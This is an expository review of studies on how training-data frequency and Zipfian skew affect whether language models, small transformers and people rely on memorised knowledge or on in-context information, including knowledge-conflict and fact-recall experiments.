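Language models recall facts about well-known subjects more reliably than facts about obscure ones, which fits the pattern in small transformers. But when a prompt states an answer, current models usually follow it for both kinds of subject, so frequency seems to affect what they can recall more than whether they rely on the prompt or on memory. People trained on a simple labelling task responded to skewed data much as small transformers did. However, at a Zipf exponent of 1, the same person or network rarely developed both in-context and in-weights learning.

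### Recall of common and rare facts

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, asked ten language models about 14,000 factual questions, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often people write about each subject. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question. The largest GPT-3 model got about 35% right overall, but only 19% on the 4,000 least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% on the same subjects, so larger models improved mainly on the more popular ones.

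The researchers then placed a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia before each question. For GPT-3, the questions split as follows:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

The paragraphs helped most with unpopular subjects, while for popular ones GPT-3 did as well or better from memory alone. In the 10% of cases where the paragraph did harm, GPT-3 could answer correctly from memory but answered wrongly when given the paragraph, which seldom contained the right answer. So the model did not reliably use the better source.

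Mallen and colleagues got better results by retrieving a paragraph only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. Their best accuracy with this method was 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points higher than the best method without a threshold. The threshold does the same job as the gate in Bryan Chan and colleagues' theory, but Mallen and colleagues had to add it from outside the model.

A wrong answer about a rare subject could mean that the fact isn't in the weights or that the model can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by testing 13 more recent models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two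 of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before answering). In the leading models, storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. With thinking, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

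These definitions make some gap between storage and recall inevitable, because one success is enough to show storage, but a model must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing a fact. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that rare items are missing from the weights because a model recalls them poorly. Similarly, the two-layer network of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues could use its stored labels only when the right one was in the context. In the newer study, models also did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could pick the answer from a list.

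These facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training data. Rare facts from elsewhere may be missing more often.

Frequency also doesn't set a sharp cut-off for learning. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart and counted how often each fact had appeared in between. Over that interval, the models learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

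### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

To see whether a language model uses memory or the prompt, researchers make the two disagree, as in the swapped-label tests on small transformers.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with about 47,000 prompts covering 218 countries. Each prompt gave a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. Seventeen of the models, including most of the older Pythia and GPT-2 models, were clearly more likely to answer with the true capital for countries that people mention often than for those mentioned less often. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect.

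Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Qwen3's training data had about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia's, so Qwen3 may have stored even the less common countries firmly. Alternatively, the team's estimates of word frequency may not match Qwen3's training data. The first explanation fits the earlier calculations, in which a model trained for long enough stores every class in a fixed set in its weights. But even the least-mentioned country must appear many times in trillions of tokens, so results on capitals are weak evidence about the rarest items.

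Other features of the prompt had large effects. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Later stages of training had inconsistent effects. On capitals, they raised the share of memorised answers by 41 points in one version of the Ministral 3 models and lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3.

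Small models sometimes gave a low share of memorised answers because they hadn't memorised the answers in the first place. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name a single author in the set of questions about books, even without a contradiction, so their answers to those questions don't show whether they prefer context.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 of Mallen and colleagues' questions. When a false statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. In four of the five models, the popularity of the question's subject made little difference.

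A subject's popularity mattered more when the model had already answered from memory before it saw the false statement. In that case, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the statement about 85% of the time, and all five models were less likely to follow it for popular subjects. The effect was largest in Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the false statement for 85% of the least popular third of subjects and 54% of the most popular third. For an obscure subject, though, the model's first answer may have been a guess, so changing it may not mean that the model overrode a memory.

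Instructions had an even larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, they followed the false statement almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the statement 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that the effect of a contradiction depends on how much knowledge the task requires.

A small transformer trained on labelled images never receives instructions, so only its data and starting weights can determine whether it relies more on memory or context. In a language model, a fact's frequency in the training data still affects how well the weights store it, but the prompt can largely determine whether the model uses that fact.

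### Eight facts in Gemini Nano 1

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested whether adding a memory to a language model makes it less likely to use the prompt. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where someone lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn in Kingston, and four used invented ones. The fine-tuned model gave the right city for six of the eight people.

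Next, they stated in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked again. Counting the published answers gives:

| | Followed the prompt | Followed the memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all eight | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model, six memorised facts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model, two facts not memorised | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model therefore answered from the prompt in four cases and from memory in two. The other two answers, "Kxxh" and "Kjee", look like miscopies of the invented city's name.

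Eight answers are far too few to estimate how often the model answers from memory. Even if they were independent, four out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The result also depended on the false city. When it was Toronto, the model almost always followed the prompt and answered from memory only for Wiesa in Warsaw. The experiment didn't vary how often each fact appeared, so it provides no evidence about common and rare facts.

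Another possible cause is that the model became worse at using prompts in general, including prompts about people it had never memorised, because none of the fine-tuning questions came with useful context. Testing it on new names would have helped to separate the two explanations.

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The study fine-tuned four open language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translation. Models trained without examples in the prompt translated worse than the original models when a test prompt contained a closely related example. Training with randomly chosen examples also weakened in-context learning. When the examples were always similar to the query, the models learned less of the task in their weights. Training with a mixture of random and similar examples preserved both in-context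 and in-weights learning.

This matches the effect of burstiness in small transformers. Malu and colleagues did not vary how common the items were, so their result supports the role of useful contexts rather than that of a Zipfian distribution.

### Does text with more rare words help in-context learning?

Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, looked for the training text that supports in-context learning, whereas the studies of factual recall start with a finished model. They searched 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens from the training data of OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. They selected passages that would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on in-context examples would.

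Brief training on fewer than 2,000 selected passages improved the model. On spam detection, for example, it raised in-context accuracy from 45% to 65%, while training on random passages raised it to 47%. Accuracy without examples in the prompt hardly changed, so the training seems to have specifically improved the model's use of examples.

Han and colleagues then fitted a Zipf exponent to the token frequencies in each passage. For all six tasks, the selected passages had a lower average exponent than random passages, so more of their tokens came from the tail. This is consistent with the small experiments, where flatter distributions favoured copying.

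But a token in the tail of one passage's frequency distribution isn't necessarily rare in the language. A common word such as "window" may appear only once in 2,048 tokens. Passages with flatter distributions also repeat tokens less, and Han and colleagues note that their selected passages were less bursty overall. Less burstiness weakens in-context learning in the labelling task, so this result supports only part of the 2022 account.

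Distant context also helped less than usual in predicting the passages' next tokens. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages may train a model to find the relevant part of a long context among distractions. This could explain the improvement without any effect of rare tokens, and the researchers describe their analysis as correlational. The model could already learn in context before the extra training, so the passages that improved this ability may not be the ones that first produced it.

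### Why text differs from the labelling task

In the labelling task, each class has one label and one frequency. Words have no fixed label, because what follows a word depends on the sentence. It is also unclear how to define a fact's frequency. Mallen and colleagues used page views of the subject, Fouilhé and colleagues used the frequency of the country's name, and *LMEnt* counted the passages in which the subject and the answer both appeared. If a famous person's birthplace is little known, that fact could be common by page views but rare by *LMEnt*'s count.

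In natural language, word frequency is also tied to meaning and grammar. "The" is common because English grammar needs it, and "enzyme" is rarer because few texts are about biochemistry. An experimenter can make any handwritten character the most common one without changing anything else, but flattening word frequencies would mean removing or rewriting sentences, which would change the topics and grammar of the training data as well as the Zipf exponent.

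Changing the word frequencies in text would also change its burstiness, because words about a topic tend to cluster in a few documents while grammatical words spread more evenly. A word's frequency in text is therefore related to how often the context helps to predict it, whereas Chan and colleagues could set the Zipf exponent and the proportion of bursty sequences separately in their 2022 experiments.

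Language models also regularly train on predictions that context can't help with because, as Bryan Chan and colleagues point out, the beginning of a document has no useful context before it. Ordinary text therefore always mixes predictions that need the weights with predictions that context can help with. Small networks can learn to make both kinds from such a mixture, even without a Zipfian distribution.

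A direct test would be to retrain a large language model with only the Zipfian exponent changed. None of these studies of language models did that, and Han and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Jeripity Venkata describes related work by Chen et al. (2025) on how repetition, inconsistency and skew in the training data affect whether models rely on memory or context. That work found that models prefer memory for facts they are confident about and context for new ones. This fits the division by frequency, but we still can't attribute language models' ability to use both memory and context to the exponent.

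### One task for people and transformers

The exponent is easier to control in experiments on people. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested 530 people and many small transformers on the same kind of rule-learning task.

Each person saw a picture in the centre of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. In training, one picture in the ring always matched the central one, and the correct digit was three steps clockwise from it. People weren't told this rule, but they saw the right answer after every trial. They could either memorise the digit for each picture or work out the rule and read the digit from the ring.

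Participants then took three tests without feedback. As in the earlier studies, the in-context test used new pictures, and the in-weights test used a familiar picture with no match in the ring. The third was a version of the swapped-label test, in which a familiar picture appeared in the ring with a different digit from the one it had in training.

The transformers were much like Reddy's two-layer network and received the pictures as random vectors. In the first experiment, about 30 people and 30 transformers trained at each of four exponents: 0, 1, 2 and 4. People had 150 training trials. With an exponent of 0, every picture was new. With an exponent of 4, one picture appeared 139 times, a second nine times and a third twice.

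The table gives average accuracy for people at the two extremes, and for a "composite" distribution from a later experiment. Guessing gets 10% right.

| Training distribution | People, in-context | People, in-weights | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse (exponent 0) | 86% | 7% | Nearly perfect in-context, chance in-weights |
| Redundant (exponent 4) | 17% | 97% | Near chance in-context, nearly perfect in-weights |
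| Composite | 66% | 57% | 62% of networks did well on both |

People averaged 86% accuracy in the last part of training regardless of the exponent, so which strategy they had learned again couldn't be inferred from training accuracy. When memory and the ring gave different answers, people and transformers trained on diverse pictures followed the ring, while those trained on redundant pictures mostly followed memory. A preregistered replication with 120 new people confirmed the main effects.

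The test drew pictures in the same skewed proportions as training, so anyone who remembered the two most common pictures would get about 99% right. By scoring 97%, the redundant group showed that they could memorise a picture after many repetitions, but not that they could memorise many pictures.

### Few learners had both abilities at an exponent of 1

In both people and transformers, the switch from using the context to using memory came at an exponent of about 1. Most individual learners had learned only one strategy. Across the four exponents, 27% of the transformers were purely in-context learners and 67% were purely in-weights learners. The remaining 7% scored above chance on both tests, but had only learned to pick a random digit from the context, which raises accuracy from one in ten to about one in seven. Only five people, or 4%, did well on both tests.

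Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that the "sweet spot" at an exponent of 1 exists only in averages over many networks. They found the same in larger networks, with up to ten layers and four heads per layer. This is a reasonable concern about Chan and colleagues' 2022 result, which they averaged over three runs, because averaging networks that each have only one ability can make it look as if each network has both.

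However, the two experiments differ in ways that could matter. In the 2022 experiment, a tenth of the training sequences were non-bursty, so recall helped on them, while every training trial in the newer study could be solved from the context. The 2022 networks also trained on about 25 times as many sequences, and the newer study's networks with an exponent of 1 were the ones that hadn't finished learning the task. Reddy reported both abilities at this exponent in a similar two-layer network. Scores for each network in the earlier studies would show how far the networks were split, which can't be seen from the averages.

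### The composite distribution was not Zipfian

For the second experiment, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew half of the queries from a uniform distribution and half from a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 2. The mixture does not follow Zipf's law. It had more trials with very common or very rare pictures than a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, and fewer with pictures in between. About 30% of the trials showed the single most common picture, compared with 17% at an exponent of 1, and at least half showed pictures that appeared about once, compared with 28%.

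With this distribution, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests. The researchers gave each person a combined score by rescaling the two accuracies so that chance was 0 and a perfect score was 1, then multiplying them. The average combined score was 0.27 with the composite distribution, 0.08 with an exponent of 2 and about zero with an exponent of 0.

The in-weights part of this result may again involve very few pictures. The in-weights test used the proportions of the skewed half, so the most common picture made up about 61% of the queries. Someone who remembered only that picture and guessed the rest would score about 65%, above the group's average of 57%. People thus combined a general rule with a few strong memories, much as small transformers copy labels in general but memorise only the most common classes.

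### Diverse examples first

A third experiment kept the composite distribution but changed the order of the pictures. One group of about 50 people saw the diverse pictures in the first half of training and the repeated ones in the second half. Another group of the same size saw the repeated pictures first.

People who started with diverse pictures did better on the in-context test, and both groups did equally well on the in-weights test. According to the fitted model, starting with diverse pictures multiplied the odds of a correct in-context answer by about 14, although the standard error gives a range of about 3 to 65. These people were also more likely to follow the ring when it contradicted their memory. There was only weak evidence that they more often had both abilities.

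Two other groups alternated between diverse and repeated blocks, and neither differed significantly from the others. The experiment therefore shows that seeing diverse examples first is better than seeing repeated examples first, but not that it is better than alternating between them.

Neither training order helped the transformers. With either order, they learned the strategy that suited the first half of training, then lost it while learning the other one. Networks that started by memorising could still learn to use the context later, whereas people who started with repeated pictures had trouble finding the rule.

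The comparison somewhat disadvantages the transformers. Each half of training lasted 60 trials for a person and about 320,000 sequences for a transformer, so the transformers had far more time to overwrite the first strategy. People also came to the task with a lifetime of experience and knew from the instructions that there was a rule to discover.

### How people looked up the answer

In the last experiment, 40 people took the tests on a blurred screen. They moved a small clear window with the mouse to see each part, which made it possible to record where they looked. On the in-context test, people trained on diverse pictures visited the matching picture in 85% of trials and the correct digit in 83%. People trained with a Zipf exponent of 2 visited them in 43% and 33% of trials.

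People usually found the matching picture first and then moved three steps to its digit, connecting only that picture to its digit. The transformers used an induction head, which first links every picture in the context to its digit and then finds the match. Anyone who follows the rule has to find the match and then the digit, so the mouse movements show that people used the rule, but not that their brains contain anything like an induction head.
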